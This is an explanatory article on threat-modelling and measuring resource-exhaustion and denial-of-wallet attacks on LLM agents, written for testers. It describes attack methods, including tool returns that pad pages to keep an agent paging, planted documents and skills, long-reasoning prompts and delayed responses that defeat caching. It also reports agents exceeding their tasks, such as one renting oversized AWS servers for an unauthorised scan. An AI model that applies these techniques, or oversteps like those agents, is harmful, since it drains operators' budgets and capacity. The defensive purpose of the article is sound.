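# Testing AI systems against attacks that drain compute, money or staff time

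## What resource-exhaustion attacks on AI systems are

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a system use so much of a limited resource that it fails, slows down or becomes too expensive to run. The attacker does not need to steal data or make the system produce forbidden text. Systems built on large language models are exposed to such attacks because their owners pay for computing by the amount of text processed, and many of these systems now determine how much text they process.

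Suppose an employee asks their company's AI agent for a report on supplier contracts. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, calls outside tools and reads the results until it judges the task done. This one queries a document service that the company connected months ago, but an attacker has since gained control of what the service returns. The service sends back a plausible but overlong page, with a note that more results are on the next page. The agent requests the next page and gets another one like it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this type. The attacker in the paper controls only the content of the service's answers, and cannot access the company's computers or passwords or change the employee's request.

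### How the bill grows

Language models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Providers charge by the token, and output (everything the model generates) usually costs several times more than input (everything it receives). Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Providers often hide this text from the customer or show only a summary, but still charge for it at the output price.

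A model keeps no memory between calls, so the host, which is the program that runs the agent, assembles the input each time. The input consists of the instructions, the employee's request, earlier messages and earlier tool returns, which are the text or data that tools have sent back. The retained history is the part that the host carries over from one call to the next. Some providers store the conversation so that the host doesn't have to resend it, but the old text still counts as input.

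The second call includes the first page from the document service, the third call includes the first two pages, and so on. By the time the agent has read the tenth page, the provider has charged for the first page ten times. If the pages are similar in length, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Many providers discount recently processed input, which lowers the bill but doesn't change this pattern.

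The host cannot simply discard old pages, because the agent may need a figure from page one to finish the report. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets the host decide what to keep. The amount to keep has also grown. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in which the average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 two years later.

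The agent doesn't stop because it chooses its next action based on the task and the results so far, and its input doesn't include the session's cost unless the host adds a running total. Zhang, Xia and colleagues call this "local cost blindness", and it makes another page of results look like progress to the model.

### Why nobody knows the price beforehand

The host can count a call's input tokens before sending it, but it can't know how long the output will be, because the model generates one token at a time until it produces an end marker. Output length depends only loosely on how hard the question is. In their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2+3. Attackers can deliberately search for such inputs, as researchers first did with "sponge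 examples", inputs crafted to raise a neural network's energy use.

A limit on output tokens gives each call a maximum price, but the operator has to set it high enough for the hardest legitimate request, so it is a poor guide to what a typical request will cost. With an agent, the number of calls is not fixed either. It depends on what the tools return, and in the document-service case the attacker writes what they return. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, says one user request can involve "dozens or hundreds of operations", and that an agent caught in a loop by accident can do the same damage. If the host sets no limit on steps or spending, nobody can work out a maximum price for the session in advance.

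### Three kinds of loss

The most familiar loss is computing capacity, which makes requests wait longer or fail. A company that runs a model on its own machines bears this loss itself. If it buys access from a provider, the provider's machines do the extra work, and the provider's other customers may face delays. Capacity can also run out without an attack. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computing power needed used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

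The second loss is money. An attack that does its damage through the victim's bill, whether or not the service stays up, is called denial of wallet. The account owner pays for the model calls, so in the example the bill goes to the company, not the employee who asked for the report. A thief who steals the account's key can run up the same bill directly. Budgets link money and capacity. If the company has capped spending per session, the padded pages use up the allowance and the report never gets written. Without a cap, the report may get written, but the bill keeps growing until it is.

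Staff time is the third resource, and the evidence on it is the thinnest. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a security vendor, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that invents a flaw and files an urgent ticket about it, after which an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The error in this example is accidental, but anyone who could provoke such tickets at will could occupy a team for days. The operator's engineers, reviewers and support staff would bear this loss, as would anyone waiting for their other work, and it would not appear on any provider's invoice.

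### Before language models

Resource-exhaustion attacks existed long before AI services sold tokens. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) slowed down common software by sending it carefully chosen data. They targeted hash tables, which normally let a program find an item in about the same time however many are stored. The program computes a number from each item and uses it to pick one of many buckets to store the item in. An attacker who knows how the number is computed can prepare items that all land in the same bucket, and the program must then search that whole bucket each time it adds another. Storing *n* items then takes time proportional to *n*² instead of *n*.

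On hostile input, the interpreter for the programming language Perl took almost two hours to do a job that normally took two seconds. Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders, was overwhelmed by data sent more slowly than a dial-up modem could send it. After six minutes, Bro was using all of its processor time and missing up to 71% of the traffic. Squid, a web cache, was affected much less. Its time to load about 143,000 addresses rose from 10.55 minutes to 14.57.

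Crosby and Wallach noted that these attacks work even on programs written in safe languages, which rule out many of the memory errors that attackers usually exploit. They also distinguished operations that are slow because of a poor choice of algorithm from operations that inherently need a lot of computation, such as the decryption a server performs when it opens a secure connection. The hash table belongs to the first group, and a better hash function provably fixes it. A call to a language model is much closer to the second group. Better engineering reduces the computation it needs, but a long input will still need more than a short one, and the owner usually wants the model to accept long inputs.

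Both groups involve an imbalance of effort. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault as letting an adversary cause excessive consumption without having to "invest equivalent work".

Cloud computing then turned wasted work into a direct expense. A cloud customer rents capacity and can rent more automatically as demand rises, so a flood of requests that would once have crashed a server may only raise the bill. Christofer Hoff, then chief security architect at the IT company Unisys, named the attack "economic denial of sustainability" in a blog post that *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) traces to November 2008. *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009), a post to a cloud-computing mailing list, described the aim as making the cloud's cost model unsustainable for the victim. The blog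 post *How to Blow Up a Cloud* (2009) noted that no such attack had happened yet, as far as its author knew. Researchers also studied fraudulent resource consumption, in which an attacker sends requests that look like ordinary visits to a website but serve only to raise its owner's metered bill.

The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions, the cloud provider runs them when events trigger them, and the developer pays for the running time. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the intentional, mass and continual triggering of such functions until the victim is financially exhausted. They had no recorded case to study, so they reasoned from known attacks on availability. The main difference they found was pace. An attack on availability must overwhelm the service all at once, whereas an attack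 on a bill can go on for months at a rate that looks like normal use. In one of their scenarios, a competitor fakes a steady rise in a start-up's usage. The start-up pays for the traffic, invests in growth because of it, and is left with the debts when the fake users vanish.

Kelly and colleagues also warned that the obvious remedies, timeouts and rate limits, turn an attack that runs up the victim's bill back into one that makes the service unavailable. A spending cap on an agent has the same drawback.

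In these cloud attacks, the attacker or a machine the attacker controls sends the requests. In the document-service case, the requests come from the victim's own agent while it does a real task for a real employee, so a firewall that looks for suspicious callers has none to block.

### How OWASP's category changed

The change shows up in the best-known list of risks for language-model applications, first published in 2023 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The fourth entry on that list was "Model Denial of Service". Its page, OWASP's *LLM04*, describes an attacker who uses a model in a way that consumes exceptionally many resources, which makes service worse for everyone and may also raise costs. Four of the page's six examples concern the context window, the maximum length of text that a model can handle at once. But one of the attack scenarios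 already resembles the document service. In it, a tool built on a language model reads a web page while answering a harmless question, and text on that page leads the tool to request many more pages.

In OWASP's 2025 edition, the entry fell to tenth place and became *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. It covers any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control, and it lists denial of wallet by name. It also covers attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk. Copying exploits the same missing limits, but the copier aims to get the answers, not to exhaust resources, so testing for one attack reveals little about the other. The definition also has a gap because it describes what the application allows *users* to do, and in the document-service case the user did nothing unusual.

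OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Unbounded Consumption now ranks sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. The new text, as Invicti quotes it, focuses on the attacker's negligible cost and names "manipulated workflows" as one route of attack.

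The rise from tenth to sixth is weaker evidence than it seems that such attacks have become common. OWASP checked its ranking against thousands of real incidents for the first time in this edition, but according to Invicti, the incident data made up only a quarter of the score and the practitioners' vote still made up the rest, so the new rank mostly reflects how worried practitioners are.

### What a tester can use

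Several methods can help determine whether a system would withstand these attacks. Code review means looking for faults in a program by reading it or analysing it with tools. A reviewer of the company's host program might find the line that adds every tool return to the history, whatever its size. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program or a model of it has a stated property, such as that no session makes more than fifty model calls.

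Much of what determines how much a running AI system can cost is outside the program, in its accounts, keys, quotas, prices, alerts, outside services and staff. Together these make up the operational layer. Operational red-teaming means attacking the deployed system, under agreed rules, to test how well its limits, alerts and staff hold up.

Most security tests look for a step that should not have happened, but the document-service case may not contain one. The company had approved the service, the pages arrived in the right format, the agent did what the employee asked, and the provider's invoice was correct. The harm comes from the total cost, and as Zhang, Xia and colleagues observe, neither a list of approved tools nor a check on the format of their answers limits that cost. What can code review, formal verification and a live exercise each establish about an attack in which every step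 is permitted?

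## Working out who could drain the system, and how

A threat model lists the ways somebody could harm a system and what an attacker would need for each. A threat model for resource exhaustion starts with what the operator can run out of, whereas most start with what an attacker might steal or break.

### From the resource to the attacker

The tester can start with invoices, because each line is something that somebody could waste. The tester then adds resources that have no line of their own, such as quotas, the number of requests the servers can handle at once, and staff hours. Each resource gets a row in a table that lists who pays, who can trigger the spending, and the entry point, which is where that person's text, file or request enters the system. The row also records what the attempt costs the attacker and what currently stops the spending.

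The person who pays for an attack is often not the person who would notice it. A support team may run an agent whose model bill goes to the engineering department, and two products may share one quota, so an attack on one stops the other. The operator's own staff can also trigger spending. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent had spent about $1,000 in a weekend.

The last column needs the most care, because many settings that look like limits only send a message. In the forum post *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student who had run up an £11,550 bill with Google Cloud warns other developers that budget alerts are not hard limits. Alerts can also come late. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), billing data lags spending by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Each entry should therefore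 give the size of the limit, the program or company that enforces it, and how long it takes to act.

Many developers build their host on an agent framework, a library of ready-made parts, and rely on the limits that come with it. Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight of these frameworks in *Agent Contracts* and found that all of them let the developer set a maximum number of iterations and a timeout, but none had a built-in cost budget. A limit on iterations doesn't restrict how much each iteration costs. Ye and Tan were proposing their own budgeting scheme, but the gap is easy to check in a framework's documentation.

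An imaginary online shop has a customer-support agent that customers can chat with without logging in. The agent can search the web and the shop's help pages, look up parcels through a data service that charges $0.10 per lookup, and hand a case to one of three employees. The host accepts up to 30 messages an hour from each browser session and allows up to 20 tool calls per message.

| Resource | Who pays | Who can trigger the spending | Entry point | What the attacker spends | What stops it now |
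|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | The shop, per token | Any visitor; authors of web pages the agent reads; the data service | Chat box, search results, lookup results | The effort of writing a script or a web page | 20 tool calls per message; an alert at $300 a day, up to a day late |
| Parcel lookups | The shop, $0.10 each | The same people | The same places | The same | 20 tool calls per message; otherwise nothing until the monthly invoice |
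| Search queries, 5,000 a day | The shop, a flat fee | The same people | The same places | The same | A hard quota, after which search fails for every customer until midnight |
| Model capacity, 40 calls at once | Customers, in waiting time | Any visitor | Chat box | A script that opens many sessions | The provider rejects further calls |
| Staff time | The shop, in wages; customers, in waiting time | Any visitor | A request to speak to a person | A few typed messages | Nothing |

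By the table's figures, one browser session can trigger up to 30 × 20 = 600 tool calls an hour. If they are all parcel lookups, the shop pays $60 an hour. If they are all searches, one session uses up the day's quota in a little over eight hours, and ten sessions do it in fifty minutes. Visitors can open as many sessions as they like, so the limit of 30 messages doesn't cap the total. These figures assume twenty calls for every message, and only a test can show whether a visitor can get the agent to make that many.

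### What the attacker controls

Every limit takes effect at a specific point in the system, and an attacker who acts beyond that point escapes it. Sorting attackers by what they control is therefore more useful than sorting them by who they are.

Someone who controls only their own prompts is subject to every limit the operator has set on messages, input length, output length, tool calls and total spending. The weakest is usually the per-user limit. It actually applies to each account or browser session, so it gives little protection if new ones are easy to get. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response company, describes criminals who automatically register accounts on commercial AI platforms, pool them and share the costs, partly to get round billing constraints.

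An attacker may instead plant text in something the system will read later, such as a product review, an email attachment or a web page. The limits on output, tool calls and session spending still apply, as does any limit on document size. The per-user limit also applies, but the usage counts against the innocent customer whose question led the agent to the document. The attacker only has to plant the text once, and every session that reads it may cost the operator more. However, the attacker can't control when the system reads the text or adapt it to what the agent does next.

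The operator of an approved tool, or anyone who has taken it over, can adapt each return to the agent's previous request, as in the document-service attack that Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied. Limits on the customer's messages do not prevent this, since one ordinary message is enough to start the session. The remaining defences are the host's own limits on the number of calls, the size of each return it accepts, and the session's total cost.

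Third-party skills are harder to classify. A skill is a package of instructions, often with program code, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. If it contains only instructions, it acts much like a planted document that every session reads, and the host's limits still apply. If it contains code that runs with the host's permissions, that code can bypass the host's counter and call the model or the paid data service directly. Then only limits outside the host still apply, such as restrictions on the machine's network access or a cap at the provider. Mandiant cites research from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which in February 2026 found skills for the agent program OpenClaw that were disguised as useful automation packages. Some of them installed software that steals passwords and keys.

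Someone who steals a key can use it without going through the victim's agent, so the host's limits don't apply. Only the limits that the provider enforces on the key or the account remain. A tester can use this case to check the last column of the table by crossing out every limit that the host enforces and seeing what is left.

### Accidents as evidence

A path that has drained a system by accident certainly exists. What remains to be shown is whether an outsider can reach it.

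Mandiant documented one such accident in its report. The details here come from *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a software vendor's commentary based on press coverage of the report. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a field with no valid content), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also had permission to write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

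That is more than four calls a second at an average of roughly $3 each. An agent that waited for each expensive model call to finish would struggle to go that fast, so this one probably ran several calls at once, or the figure includes calls to other paid services. Either way, a tester should check whether a limit on steps covers the whole job or only one of several loops running in parallel.

A tester who feeds the agent malformed records, and makes its formatting tool fail, has a good chance of setting off the same loop on a test account. Churchill therefore goes too far in arguing that no adversarial testing would have caught the fault because there was no adversary. Whether somebody could set off the loop on purpose depends on who can get a malformed value into the ledger. At many companies, suppliers submit invoices electronically, so the table should have a row for this question.

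*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) contains the largest collection of such accidents and presents a spending-limit library written in the Rust programming language. Khan catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which agents built on public frameworks overran their budgets between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Khan chose 21 projects, nearly all with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about excessive cost. Searches for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" gave 167 candidate reports. Khan kept 110 that mentioned a loss, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. These comprise the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

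A second rater labelled the reports independently as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. The two raters agreed on 89.4% of labels. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 35%. Kappa is 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This result doesn't directly support the number 63, because Khan reached that number by a separate grouping that doesn't match the raters' labels one to one. The raters labelled 82 of the 110 reports as bugs, fixed or unfixed.

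Khan also sorted the reports by mechanism. The biggest groups are retry loops (27 reports) and costs that the operator couldn't see or the software miscounted (22). Others cover inputs that keep growing, agents that hand work to too many other agents, and images that use far more tokens than expected. The raters agreed much less on these groups, with a kappa of 0.44. They could reliably recognise only hidden or miscounted costs and token-heavy images. A tester can use the eight mechanisms as a checklist, but shouldn't conclude that retry loops are twice as common as growing inputs.

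The catalogue also cannot show how common overruns are. Khan acknowledges selecting projects partly because they had reported the problem. The catalogue doesn't count sessions that went well, and it omits commercial products with private fault trackers. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found relevant reports in 12 of them. A single rater did that coding, and the result measures the share of projects with reports, not how often an agent overruns in use. Khan found no case in which anything had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but people rarely file a fault report about a limit that worked.

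Most losses in the catalogue are modest. One user lost about $2,150, the largest amount listed, and another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The catalogue is most useful for showing what can trigger a loss. A failed tool call, a large image or a long conversation was enough, and outsiders can bring about all three in many public-facing agents.

### Who would want to

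In one well-documented case, outsiders tried to worsen an accident that was already under way. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing, mostly on small rented servers. In May 2026, somebody gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. InfoQ reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment, then applied its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

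Meanwhile, members of DN42 had been feeding the agent misleading information to waste its resources, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Causes $6,531 AWS Bill by Attempting Unauthorized Network Scan*. Lan Tian's first-hand account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and is filed under "Fun". Egress is data leaving Amazon's network, which Amazon charges for. InfoQ attributes the bill to the servers and their duplicates, so it is unclear how much the members added. But they tried to drain a stranger's account only for amusement and to get rid of a nuisance.

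There is much better evidence for attackers who want free computing. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes thieves who use or sell access to models on other people's accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the charges have in some cases passed $100,000 in a day. These thieves want the model's output, and the victim's loss is a by-product.

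The evidence about competitors and extortionists comes mainly from analogy with other online services. Kelly and colleagues imagined a competitor inflating a start-up's bill for cloud services. Criminals have long flooded websites with traffic and demanded money to stop, and the same threat would make sense against an AI service. A supplier that charges per call also has a motive, since it earns more when the agent calls again. In the shop example, the data service gets $0.10 for every lookup it can make seem necessary.

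One reason so little is known is that an invoice doesn't show which of these cases caused the charges. The accounting agent's bill would have looked the same if a supplier had planted the bad value. The lack of a known motive is therefore a poor reason to remove a path from the list. Motive is more useful for deciding how fast a test should spend. An extortionist wants the victim to notice and will spend quickly, while a competitor would rather spend slowly enough to avoid triggering alerts for months. A limit that catches one can easily miss the other, so important paths are worth testing at both speeds.

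### Which paths to test first

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack, so the tester has to rank paths by things they can find out. The first is the most a path can cost, which is the rate of spending multiplied by the time until a person or a hard cap stops it. In the shop, nothing stops the parcel lookups until the monthly invoice. One browser session running at its limit for 30 days would cost 60 × 24 × 30 = $43,200. The same session can also exhaust the search quota, but that loss ends at midnight.

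The next ranking factors are how many people can reach the entry point and how much money or effort they need to do so. A path open to any anonymous visitor ranks above one that requires control of the data service, unless the second could cause a far greater loss. A path goes to the top if the operator's logs show that it has already produced an unusually expensive session, because it can evidently drain the system even without an attacker.

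On this basis, the shop should test the parcel lookups first. The handover to staff is nearly as urgent, because anyone can request it and nothing limits the requests. Model tokens are harder to rank until somebody measures what an expensive conversation costs. Search ranks lower, although a shop whose customers depend on it might reasonably rank it higher.

One mistake that can leave a path off the list is counting only outages as harm. An agent that makes twenty lookups for every parcel question may still answer every customer correctly and promptly, so a team that monitors only speed and errors won't notice the extra lookups.

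Another mistake is to assume that an approved tool is safe. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant to copy confidential code to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant could do this because GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. The test was about theft, but approving a tool doesn't limit its costs either.

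Testers also tend to forget the operator's own retries. Suppose the library that calls the model tries a failing call up to three times, the host tries a failing step three times, and a job scheduler runs a failing job three times. One persistent fault can then cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. An attacker who can produce the fault gets the extra attempts without further effort, and the host's step counter may record only a fraction of them. Failed attempts can still cost money, because a provider may charge for an answer it was still generating when the host stopped waiting.

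## Measuring how much an attack drains

The online shop couldn't rank attacks on its model bill because nobody had measured what an expensive conversation costs. There is no standard way to measure this cost. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, audits six public benchmarks and finds that none covers attacks that disrupt a service. Researchers therefore choose their own measures, and published results range from less than 1 to more than 14,000.

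### What to record

The provider's usage record for each model call is the best source of token counts, but it may split the input into several figures. Many providers keep a cache, a temporary store of recently processed input, and some charge different prices for writing to it and reading from it. A sample record in Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, shows 105 input tokens, 7,345 tokens written to the cache and 7,123 read from it. A host that logged only the first figure would miss 99% of the input in that record. Testers who add reasoning tokens to the output figure may count them twice, because some providers already include them in it.

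The number of calls should include retries and failed attempts, even if the host's own counter skips them. Paid tools need a separate count because they can carry their own fees. Anthropic, for instance, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches on top of the charge for the tokens in the results.

The tester then calculates the cost twice, once with every input token at the list price and once with cache discounts. The list-price figure is easier to compare between runs, and the discounted one is closer to the invoice. The tester saves the run's settings and a dated copy of the price list with the results. Zhang and colleagues lack the price-list version, cache policy and turn limit for their main set of sessions, so nobody can repeat those sessions exactly.

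Testers should also record each run's latency (the time from request to final answer) and whether the agent completed the task. An attack can drain resources while the agent still completes its tasks. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool to raise one model's average output from 260 tokens to 81,830, while its success rate fell only from 98.1% to 96.2%. Testers should keep failed runs in the data too, because they can be the most expensive. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious skill on the agent program OpenClaw, and the most expensive combination of model and attack setting was the only one that didn't return the expected answer.

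### The cost of retained history

Suppose the first call has an input of P tokens and each tool return adds T tokens to the history. The second call then has P + T input tokens, the third has P + 2T, and the last of N calls has P + (N − 1)T. Adding them up gives

total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With P = 2,000, T = 1,000 and N = 20, the total is 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 tokens, or 115 times the first call. A session that stops after three calls processes 9,000 tokens, or 4.5 times the first call. The table shows the input cost of both sessions for two current models, based on Anthropic's price list and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

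| | 3 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 9,000 | 230,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, list price | $0.036 | $0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with caching | $0.021 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, list price | $0.09 | $2.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with caching | $0.055 | $0.47 |

The caching rows assume that the host pays to write each token to the cache once and to read it on every later call. The longer session writes 21,000 tokens and reads 209,000. For Opus 5.5, writing costs $5 per million tokens and reading costs $0.20, compared with a normal input price of $4. Caching cuts the longer session's cost by 84%, but that session still costs seven times as much as the shorter one.

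An attacker may be able to remove the caching discount. Anthropic's cheaper type of cache entry lasts five minutes, so a tool that takes longer to respond could make the host write the whole history to the cache again at every call. The 20-call session would then cost $1.15, more than it would without caching. A tester can check this by delaying a test tool's responses, if the host's timeout allows it.

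The price per token can also jump when a request is long. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a request has more than 100,000 input tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole request. If each return had 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the eleventh call would exceed that threshold.

The formula leaves out the model's output, which can account for much of the cost and which the host may also add to the history. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured 2,700 coding runs with the model Kimi K3 and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight other models and found that input dominated the cost even with caching. Smékal notes that the split depends on the prices and the share of cached input, so testers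 have to measure it on their own system.

### Why published factors can't be compared

An amplification factor is the resource used under attack divided by a baseline, so it depends on the choice of baseline. The 20-call session used 115 times as much input as its own first call, but 26 times as much as the 3-call session.

A factor based on the first call also depends heavily on that call's length. If the first input had been 20 tokens instead of 2,000, the 20-call session would have processed 190,400 tokens, 17% fewer, but its factor would have risen from 115 to 9,520.

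Zhang and colleagues' highest figure, 14,293, uses this baseline, on which even ordinary sessions usually score well above 1. It came from the model Mistral-Large, whose median score was 23.7 in ordinary sessions and about 4,337 under the type of attack that produced the highest figure. The second median is 183 times the first, but even this comparison is rough because the ordinary sessions had a different task.

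*Beyond Max Tokens* reports that attacks increased output tokens by a factor of up to 658 compared with a normal run. Mistral Large had the highest factor, generating 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 normally. Yet 57,255 was the fewest tokens generated under attack in any of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark that Zhou and colleagues tested. Seed-32B generated the most, 90,298, but its factor was only 95 because it normally generated 950.

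*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses short prompts that make a model reason at great length. It reports an average of 286.7 output tokens per input token, but the model generated only six to seven times as many tokens as for ordinary queries.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| The session's first call | How much did the input grow during the session? | Up to 14,293 times (Zhang and colleagues) |
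| A normal run | How much more than usual does the attack use? | Up to 658 times the output (Zhou and colleagues) |
| The attacker's prompt | How much work does each token sent by the attacker cause? | 286.7 times on average (Liu and colleagues) |
| A normal session with the same number of calls | How much do the altered returns add if the agent makes no extra calls? | 0.88 to 1.31 times the cost (Zhang and colleagues) |

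The last row comes from a separate experiment in which Zhang and colleagues held both the normal and the attacked sessions to four turns and four tool calls, ran each combination five times, and calculated the cost after cache discounts. Fixing the number of calls removes the attacker's main way of raising the cost. In their larger set of sessions, those with more turns generally had much higher factors. The ratio of 0.88 came from an attack that starts with small returns and enlarges them later, and four turns probably gave it little time to enlarge them.

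Neither the 14,293 nor the 1.31 measures how much money a victim would lose. Zhang and colleagues could price 69 of the attacked sessions. At list prices, the most expensive of these cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions.

### From factors to losses

An attack that multiplies a request's cost by a smaller factor can still add more to the bill if the request was more expensive to begin with. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack raised the cost of a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro from $0.02 to $0.29, a factor of 14.79, and the cost of a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from $0.19 to $1.01, a factor of 5.41. The increase in dollars was about three times as large for the Claude request.

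The gap can be much wider between different products. Multiplying the cost of a $0.0001 classification request by 1,000 adds about 10 cents, while doubling the cost of a $5 coding job adds $5. An attacker would have to send about 50 of the classification requests to add as much cost as one of the coding jobs.

The attacker's own spending also matters, and much of it may come before the attack starts. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) explains how to calculate the cost of searching for an effective prompt. An attacker who searches on their own copy of a model pays for electricity, and that cost is the running time multiplied by the average power and the price per unit of electricity. An attacker who searches on a paid service pays for the tokens in every trial, so *ThinkTrap* (2025) assumes a limited token budget. A plain request for a very long answer requires no search.

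If the search costs F dollars, each attempt costs the attacker c, and each attempt costs the victim V more than normal, then after n attempts

victim's loss per dollar of attacker's cost = nV / (F + nc)

If F = $40, c = $0.001 and V = $0.30, then after ten attempts the victim has lost $3 and the attacker has spent just over $40, so the ratio is below 0.1. After 10,000 attempts the victim has lost $3,000 and the attacker has spent $50, so the ratio is 60. When further attempts are free, as they are for someone who has planted a web page that many agents read, the ratio has no upper limit.

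These ratios depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. *Security Without Detection* (2025), which proposes a network defence that makes attacks expensive, calculates that an attacker whose time is worth $1 an hour would pay 640 times as much as the defender. If the attacker's time is worth $50 an hour and computing is more expensive, the ratio is 62,400. A tester should state those assumptions and report the victim's loss in dollars next to the ratio.

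Time to exhaustion is how long the money or capacity lasts under attack, and therefore how long anyone has to react. For a budget, it is the amount left divided by the total rate of spending, including normal use. Suppose the online shop had a hard cap of $300 a day and its customers used $8 of model calls an hour. An attacker keeps 20 chats open, each of which costs $0.92, ends after four minutes and is replaced by a new one. The attack costs 20 × 15 × $0.92 = $276 an hour, so the cap would stop the service after 300/(276 + 8) hours, or about 63 minutes. With caching, each chat would cost $0.15 and the budget would last almost six hours. The shop has no hard cap, only an alert that can arrive a day late, and by then the uncached attack could have cost more than $6,600.

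The number of calls a server is handling at once equals the rate of new calls multiplied by how long each call lasts. For example, a shop's provider might allow it 40 calls at once. If customers normally use 10 of these and each attacking call lasts a minute, one new attacking call every two seconds fills the other 30 within a minute. Longer calls let the attacker do this with fewer requests.

An attack can degrade service for other users long before it fills every slot. To measure this, the tester runs the same ordinary requests with and without the attack and compares their speed and failure rate. Zhou and colleagues did this on their own server and found that the attack roughly halved the speed of ordinary requests. In the worst case, speed fell from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens a second. Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which a tenth of the traffic was hostile. The hostile traffic took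 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved throughput for everyone else. A company that rents access to a model can't see the provider's other customers, but it can measure delays and rejected calls in its other products.

### How many runs are enough

Agents often take a different path each time they do the same task, so comparing one run under attack with one normal run gives only weak evidence of how much the attack drains. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but token use could differ by up to 30 times between runs.

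Smékal ran each setting 15 times and measured a typical spread of 1.34. This is a geometric standard deviation, which means that about two-thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and the typical amount multiplied by 1.34, if costs follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A common statistical rule then gives the number of runs needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (ln s / ln r)²

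Here s is the spread and r is the cost ratio the tester wants to detect. With that many runs in each group, the tester has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the spread is 1.34, detecting a 20% increase takes about 41 normal and 41 attacked runs, while detecting a doubling takes about three of each. Five runs in each group can reliably detect only ratios of about 1.7 or more. Zhang and colleagues' ratios near 1 are therefore rough estimates, even though their four-turn sessions probably varied less than Smékal's coding runs.

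Repeating a test under one setting has limited value. When Smékal used trial runs of a new task to predict its cost under other instructions and reasoning settings, going from one trial to ten cut the typical error only from 36% to 25%. It is better to spread the runs over several tasks. It also helps to alternate normal and attacked runs, because an earlier run can fill the cache for a later one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same set-up got 14.7% of its input from the cache when it ran first and 42.7% when it ran second.

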